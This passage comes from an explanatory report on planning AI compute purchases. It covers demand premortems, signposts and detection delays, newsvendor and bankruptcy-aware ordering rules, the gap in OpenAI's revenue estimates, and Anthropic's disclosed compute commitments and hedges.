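Charging each team market rent for its chips, out of a fixed budget, would help expose the problem because some teams would return part of their share. The company could also track revenue per dollar of compute, which at Anthropic fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third, according to PYMNTS. The fall doesn't prove that demand was weak, since Anthropic had bought expensive short-term compute and cut prices.

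Internal prices work badly for research, because nobody knows what an experiment is worth until it succeeds. Rao said that developing a model today may open a market that brings in revenue six months later. Spare compute can therefore help create the demand that the plan predicted. Conversely, a company that orders too little may have to ration compute and lose some customers, which makes its low forecast appear to have been right.

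When suppliers invest in their customers, the need for compute is even harder to measure. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their clouds. Ehsan points out that it is hard to tell how much of this demand would exist without the investment.

### The $20 billion gap at OpenAI

Outsiders who don't trust a company's own forecast often extrapolate from its published figures instead. In late September 2026, news organizations reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was close to $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times cited investor documents that put the figure at nearly $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

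Part of the gap arose because Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. The difference is large because about half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, according to The Irish Times. Investors comparing the two companies raised OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's method and arrived at $40 billion for August, as Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains.

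The extrapolation also seems to have counted some growth twice. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that after OpenAI told investors revenue had grown 70 percent, the extrapolation added 70 percent to the $40 billion, giving $68 billion. But the 70 percent was OpenAI's growth over the whole third quarter, and the $40 billion already included the part that happened by August.

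Accounts of the episode conflict. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that a source told CNBC the $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated a figure near $70 billion at an investor event. It isn't possible to say how much of the gap came from the way revenue was counted and how much from the double-counted growth.

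A quick check would have raised doubts. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year. Growth of 70 percent would bring that to $46 billion, and partners' sales would have had to add more than $20 billion a year to reach $70 billion.

The correction lowered share prices but did not change anyone's need for compute. Intel, Nvidia and other chip companies fell 3 to 7 percent in a day, according to Stephan (2026) in *OpenAI sorgt für Unruhe bei Aktien von Intel, Marvell, Micron, Arm*. She points out that the lower figure is not evidence of a collapse in demand. OpenAI still expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, so the wrong estimate may prove to have been only three months early. But a forecaster's cone that starts at $70 billion instead of $50 billion is 40 percent too high at every later date.

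Revenue for a completed quarter is safer to use than a run rate, but it quickly goes out of date when growth is fast. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, 16 percent below its run rate at the end of October.

### Imagining demand far above plan

A premortem on a demand shortfall produces only reasons to order less compute. Klein's "Double-Barreled" version corrects this by adding a second failure, in which the company ordered far too little.

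To give the two failures equal weight, the leader should choose two that are about equally likely. In the example, the plan is 10 gigawatts and the low failure is needing less than 3, the 10th percentile of the illustrative cone. Because demand grows by multiplication, the matching high failure is needing more than 36 gigawatts, the 90th percentile. Many people would choose 17 instead, since it is about as far above 10 as 3 is below, but in the cone the company has about a three-in-ten chance of needing more than that. If the group finds 36 too absurd to explain, the leader can go back to 20 and tell people that this failure is more likely than the low one.

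The second statement also has to describe a failure, because "We succeeded beyond our hopes" encourages people to congratulate themselves. A better version is "It is June 30, 2028. We need 36 gigawatts, we have 10, and our largest customers are leaving because we can't serve them." Half the group starts with the demand shortfall and half with the demand surge, and then they switch.

Insiders may have more to say about the surge than about the shortfall. Rao said that existing customers were increasing their spending more than fivefold a year, and that Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, was growing faster than Claude Code had at the same age. Someone who had tried an unreleased model in late 2025 might have written that it would open a market missing from the plan.

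The second exercise takes time, and salespeople may use it to argue for the larger order they already wanted. It also provides no way to weigh the risk of ordering too much against the risk of ordering too little. Ordering too much can ruin a company faster, so the company may need more protection against that error even if both are equally likely.

### Are these exercises worth running?

There is a serious case that these methods are useless on a steep trend. Since 2023, people who extended Anthropic's revenue growth have mostly done better than people who explained why it would slow. The explanations were often sensible. Slow adoption by large firms was a real problem throughout, but revenue still grew tenfold, so identifying the problem did not help anyone predict revenue. An exercise that produces plausible reasons for a slowdown whether or not one is coming provides no warning.

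The case for the exercises is that steep growth makes timing mistakes expensive. If demand arrives six months late, a company growing at 0.02 a month needs 11 percent less compute than it ordered, compared with 42 percent less at 0.09 and 70 percent less at 0.20. A utility can recover from a six-month delay it hadn't considered, but an AI company that pays for its compute whether or not it uses it may not recover.

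The first argument is stronger when a planner is estimating the most likely demand. A premortem should not move that estimate unless someone contributes a new fact, such as a customer's decision to leave. The second is stronger when the company is deciding how to survive a wrong forecast, because identifying a possible cause can justify a cheap precaution even if nobody can say when it will occur. Rao's three answers were a good reason for Anthropic to want contracts it could leave early, like the SpaceX deal, but a poor reason to order less compute in May 2026.

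## Signposts, contracts and how much to order

A contract that Anthropic can leave early protects it only if its planners notice a slowdown in time to leave. They can choose signposts, which are measurable signs that demand is moving toward one part of the cone, and decide beforehand what reading would change an order.

### Choosing signposts

In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted an executive who called the risk of firms switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." Anthropic's revenue then grew 47 percent in the third quarter, much more slowly than in the second. A planner who had set no threshold could say either that the warning had come true or that it was a false alarm.

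Thresholds can come from the plan. The company in the premortem example expects its need for compute to grow at 0.09 a month, or 72 percent in six months. On a steady path to its 10th percentile, the need would grow only 12 percent in six months. A growth rate halfway between the two gives a threshold of 39 percent. The other thresholds below are illustrative.

| Cause of low demand | Signpost | Threshold | Source | When to check |
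|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Compute used by existing customers | Grows less than 39% in six months | Usage records | June 30, 2027 |
| Lost customers | Spending by the five largest customers | Falls by a third while their total AI spending rises | Sales records and interviews | End of each quarter |
| Plateau in capability | Doubling time of METR's time horizons | Over 7 months for two model generations in a row | METR | After each major release |
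| Efficiency gains | Compute per task on a fixed set of tasks | Halves while the number of tasks grows by less than half | The company's engineers | After each major release |
| Industry-wide surplus | Hourly rental price of chips | Falls 25% in three months | Quotes from cloud providers | Monthly |
| Overbuying | Share of chips that teams give up when charged market rent | Above 15% for a quarter | Finance department | End of each quarter |
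| Suppliers unable to borrow | Interest rate on chip debt without a guarantee | Above 12% | Bond prices | Monthly |

Anthropic publishes a figure close to the one in the first row. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900. Because the figure compares spending with a year earlier, it is slow to show when growth stops. If those customers had raised their spending by the same percentage each month for a year and then held it flat, the figure would still be 300 percent six months later.

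Customer losses are easier to monitor, since Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. A late model release doesn't necessarily mean that research has plateaued. For example, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

Token prices alone are a poor signpost. They fell 97 percent from the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak, yet the need for compute kept growing. Prices are more useful when a company also discloses its margins. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5 "while preserving our margins." If that is right, Anthropic's own cost of serving each task also fell by about 40 percent, and a single release went most of the way to the threshold for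 efficiency gains.

### How long a slowdown takes to detect

Suppose a company plans for a monthly growth rate g and wants to know whether the true rate is lower by d. Monthly growth varies around the true rate with standard deviation v, so the average over n months has a standard error of v/√n. The planner raises the alarm when the average falls more than zₐ·v/√n below the plan. With zₐ = 1.645, this happens by chance 5 percent of the time when growth is on plan. To catch a real slowdown 80 percent of the time, the slower rate has to lie a further z_b·v/√n below the alarm line, with z_b = 0.84. The whole gap is therefore

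d = (zₐ + z_b)·v/√n

and solving for n gives

n = ((zₐ + z_b)·v/d)²

If v and d are both 0.10, n is about six months.

| Slowdown in annual growth | d | Months to detect if v = 0.10 | Months to detect if v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-fold to 4.6-fold (Anthropic's revenue, mid-2026) | 0.17 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 11-fold to 3.3-fold | 0.10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2.9-fold to 1.3-fold (the example company's plan and low end) | 0.07 | 13 | 3 |
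| 10-fold to 5-fold (Dario Amodei's bankruptcy case) | 0.058 | 18 | 5 |

A sudden drop like Anthropic's in the third quarter is quickly visible. The slowdown that Amodei said would bankrupt an overcommitted buyer takes about a year and a half to confirm, as long as Anthropic's longest usual lead time. When Anthropic announced a large order of Google chips in October 2025, it expected more than a gigawatt to be running by the end of 2026, about 14 months later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. A buyer in that position could receive everything it had ordered before it knew which growth path it was on.

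The delays also add up. A company that takes six months to confirm a slowdown and orders compute 18 months ahead will keep receiving compute ordered on the old assumptions for two years after the slowdown begins.

Weekly data would not help much. If the weekly shocks to demand are independent, the best estimate of the growth rate depends only on where demand started and ended. A second signpost that is equally noisy but has unrelated errors would halve the delay, though it would help less if both signposts draw on the same customers.

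More signposts also mean more false alarms. If seven independent signposts each have a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in any round of checks is 30 percent. Lowering the rate to 1 percent would lengthen the delay from six months to ten. A company could instead act on a single alarm when the action is minor, such as postponing a signature by a month, and require two alarms before giving up capacity.

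### The newsvendor rule

The planner has to place most orders before the evidence is available, and so needs a rule for choosing how much to order. The standard rule is the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short, mainly lost profit, and Co the cost of having one unit idle. Let F(Q) be the chance that demand turns out to be below the order Q. One more unit saves Cu if demand exceeds Q and wastes Co if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as

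Cu·(1 − F(Q)) > Co·F(Q)

The buyer should stop where the two sides are equal, which is at

F(Q) = Cu/(Cu + Co)

If a missing unit costs three times as much as an idle one, the buyer should order up to the 75th percentile of demand. In the 24-month example cone, that is 291 times today's demand. If demand came in at the 10th percentile, 23 times today's, 92 percent of the order would sit idle. There is a 56 percent chance that more than half the order will be idle. Ordering this much still makes sense because profits are so high when demand is near the top of the cone.

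The result depends on the costs of ordering too little and too much, which are hard to estimate even with a company's accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. After paying for that, partner fees and marketing, it had 66 percent of its $16.29 billion in revenue left, or about $4.50 for each dollar of serving compute. If each dollar of idle compute is a dollar lost, the rule gives an order at the 82nd percentile of forecast demand.

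But Anthropic can't keep selling its models without research, which uses most of its compute. In the third quarter it earned $1.70 in revenue for each dollar spent on all compute, leaving at most 70 cents of profit. On that basis, the rule gives the 41st percentile. For the example company, that means ordering 8 gigawatts instead of 25.

The higher figure suits a company that is turning customers away and could serve them immediately with its existing models. Over 18 months, the company probably has to expand research as well, so a figure closer to the lower one fits better. Both figures are averages, and the last chip a company buys usually earns less than the average chip.

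Short-term rental also limits the cost of ordering too little. If the company can rent each missing unit at twice the normal price, it loses only the extra rent, and the rule drops to ordering for median demand. This works only while chips are available to rent, and they may not be in a severe chip shortage.

### Why the risk of bankruptcy lowers the order

The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit, which makes sense if the buyer can repeat the decision many times and cover losses in bad years with profits from good ones. A company that could go bankrupt in one bad year can't count on later profits to cover the loss.

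Suppose the example company pays one unit of money to rent a gigawatt for a year and earns four units of revenue from each gigawatt it uses. It forgoes three units of profit for each gigawatt it needs but hasn't rented, and loses one unit for each gigawatt it rents but doesn't use. It has five units in cash and goes bankrupt if revenue and cash together can't cover the rent.

| Order | Average profit before bankruptcy costs | Bankrupt if it needs less than | Chance |
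|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 20.6 | 1.25 GW | 1.8% |
| 15 GW | 24.0 | 2.5 GW | 8% |
| 20 GW | 24.8 | 3.75 GW | 16% |

The rule gives an order of about 20 gigawatts. Raising the order from 15 to 20 gigawatts adds less than 4 percent to average profit but doubles the chance of bankruptcy. Average profit hardly changes with order size near the rule's optimum, so the company loses little by ordering a little less. If bankruptcy would destroy future profits worth 30 units, the best order is about 14.5 gigawatts, the 64th percentile. If it would destroy 100 units, the best order is 10.5 gigawatts, barely above the median.

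Increasing cash from five units to 15 also lets a company order 20 gigawatts instead of 10 at the same 1.8 percent risk. This fits Krishna Rao's remark that Anthropic had raised so much money mainly because of the cone of uncertainty.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's stock market listing in November left it with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The amended prospectus puts its commitments at $895.4 billion as of September 30, 2026. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. After the first year, payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs, its cash would cover its commitments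 until early 2029.

Anthropic's revenue won't fall to zero, so bankruptcy in the next year or two looks unlikely. After that, the risk depends on growth. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it doesn't expect revenue to keep growing as fast as it has and can't promise any further growth, according to Financial Express. It also warns that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit.

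It is less clear how much of the total Anthropic must pay regardless of use. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion comes from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, which leaves 76 percent firm. These agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the coming year's payments, less than two months of SpaceX rent, so they seem to exclude most of the SpaceX deal. If the total includes that deal in full, the share Anthropic can't avoid paying is closer to two-thirds.

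Press reports in the autumn gave several smaller totals:

- In late September, CNA reported at least $518 billion from a confidential draft. This is the sum for six partners, with SpaceX at $84.5 billion, before Anthropic enlarged that deal. About 80 percent was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.
- A later draft had over $600 billion, with another $150 billion possible from negotiations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.
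- UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* adds $417 billion of agreements to $125 to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. It dates the agreements to the end of 2025, but Anthropic's purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then. Yeni Şafak's wording, "since late 2025," fits better.
- Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, give a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for the contracts listed in the first public filing, which left Anthropic's own total blank.
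- Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* gives $314 billion for purchase commitments alone, a category that leaves out equipment leases.

The $807 billion includes up to $170 billion for deals with Google and AMD with no fixed price, which the $895.4 billion excludes. Without those deals, the named contracts come to $637 billion. Even after a later increase in the Google contract, at least $250 billion of Anthropic's own total must come from agreements that the first filing did not describe individually. Long data center leases probably account for much of it, since the payments run to 2045 and the named contracts end by 2036. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found one such lease, a 20-year agreement for 401 megawatts in Kentucky, in a supplier's filing.

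By November 12 the total had reached $900.9 billion, with another $150 to $175 billion for deals without fixed amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

### Hedges and whom they protect

Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and says it matches each job to the chips that suit it best. Pooling reduces the reserve a company needs. Suppose the needs for inference and research each have a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts and vary independently. Separate pools would need 4 gigawatts of reserve to cover one standard deviation in each, while a shared pool would need 2.8 gigawatts to cover one standard deviation in the total. The saving disappears if both needs fall together, as they might after a plateau.

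Exit clauses protect against a fall in total demand. If Anthropic took six months to confirm a slowdown and then gave SpaceX 90 days' notice, it would pay about $28 billion between the start of the slowdown and its exit, compared with up to $120.5 billion for the whole deal. But SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice, which exposes Anthropic at the high end of its cone. In a shortage, SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models or demand a higher price.

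Other cancellation rights depend on the supplier failing to deliver. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Anthropic's $41.3 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud provider, if Lambda doesn't secure its data center lease in time. That protects Anthropic from paying for chips that have no data center to run in, but doesn't let it cancel if customers stop buying.

Anthropic can also defer some payments. Under a March 2026 deal, it may cover certain lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The notes normally pay 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 15 percent below the market price. Paying in notes saves cash in a bad year at shareholders' expense, and that expense is greater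 if weak demand causes Anthropic to miss the revenue conditions.

Resale is less dependable. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reports. Anthropic's largest lease, through Broadcom, is for Google's chips.

Supplier guarantees mainly protect lenders. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Anthropic benefits because the guarantee makes the loans cheaper and larger, but it does not reduce Anthropic's rent.

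Staged lending has a similar limit. In the earlier chip deal that Epoch AI traced, staging keeps the debt in line with the equipment lenders could seize, but Anthropic still has to pay the whole lease. Staging protects the buyer only if the buyer can stop between stages.

### Changing the example order

A buyer can pay for an option on some of the capacity instead of ordering it all outright. Suppose the example company needs up to 10 gigawatts and signs for 7, with an option on the other 3. Across the scenarios in its cone, it would use an average of 1.7 of those 3 gigawatts, so a firm order would waste 43 percent of the rent on them. The option is worth at most that 43 percent to a buyer who cares only about average profit and can decide on the day of delivery. A buyer who has to decide earlier should pay less, and one who fears bankruptcy can pay more.

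The company could add 5 gigawatts that it can cancel on 90 days' notice. It would then have access to 15 gigawatts, about the best order if bankruptcy counts as a loss of 30 units, but be committed to only 7. This would make its total order larger than it was before the premortem while reducing the amount it is committed to.

The company must still decide when to give up the flexible part. It needs about 13 months, until mid-January 2028, to tell whether demand is following the plan or the low end. That leaves five and a half months before the June delivery. The company planned for inference to grow from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 by mid-January, and the alarm line is 1.1. If inference needs less than 1.1 gigawatts, the company drops the option and gives notice on the 5 gigawatts. Its managers should write this rule down when they sign, because by January the people who argued for the larger order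 will have reasons to wait another quarter.
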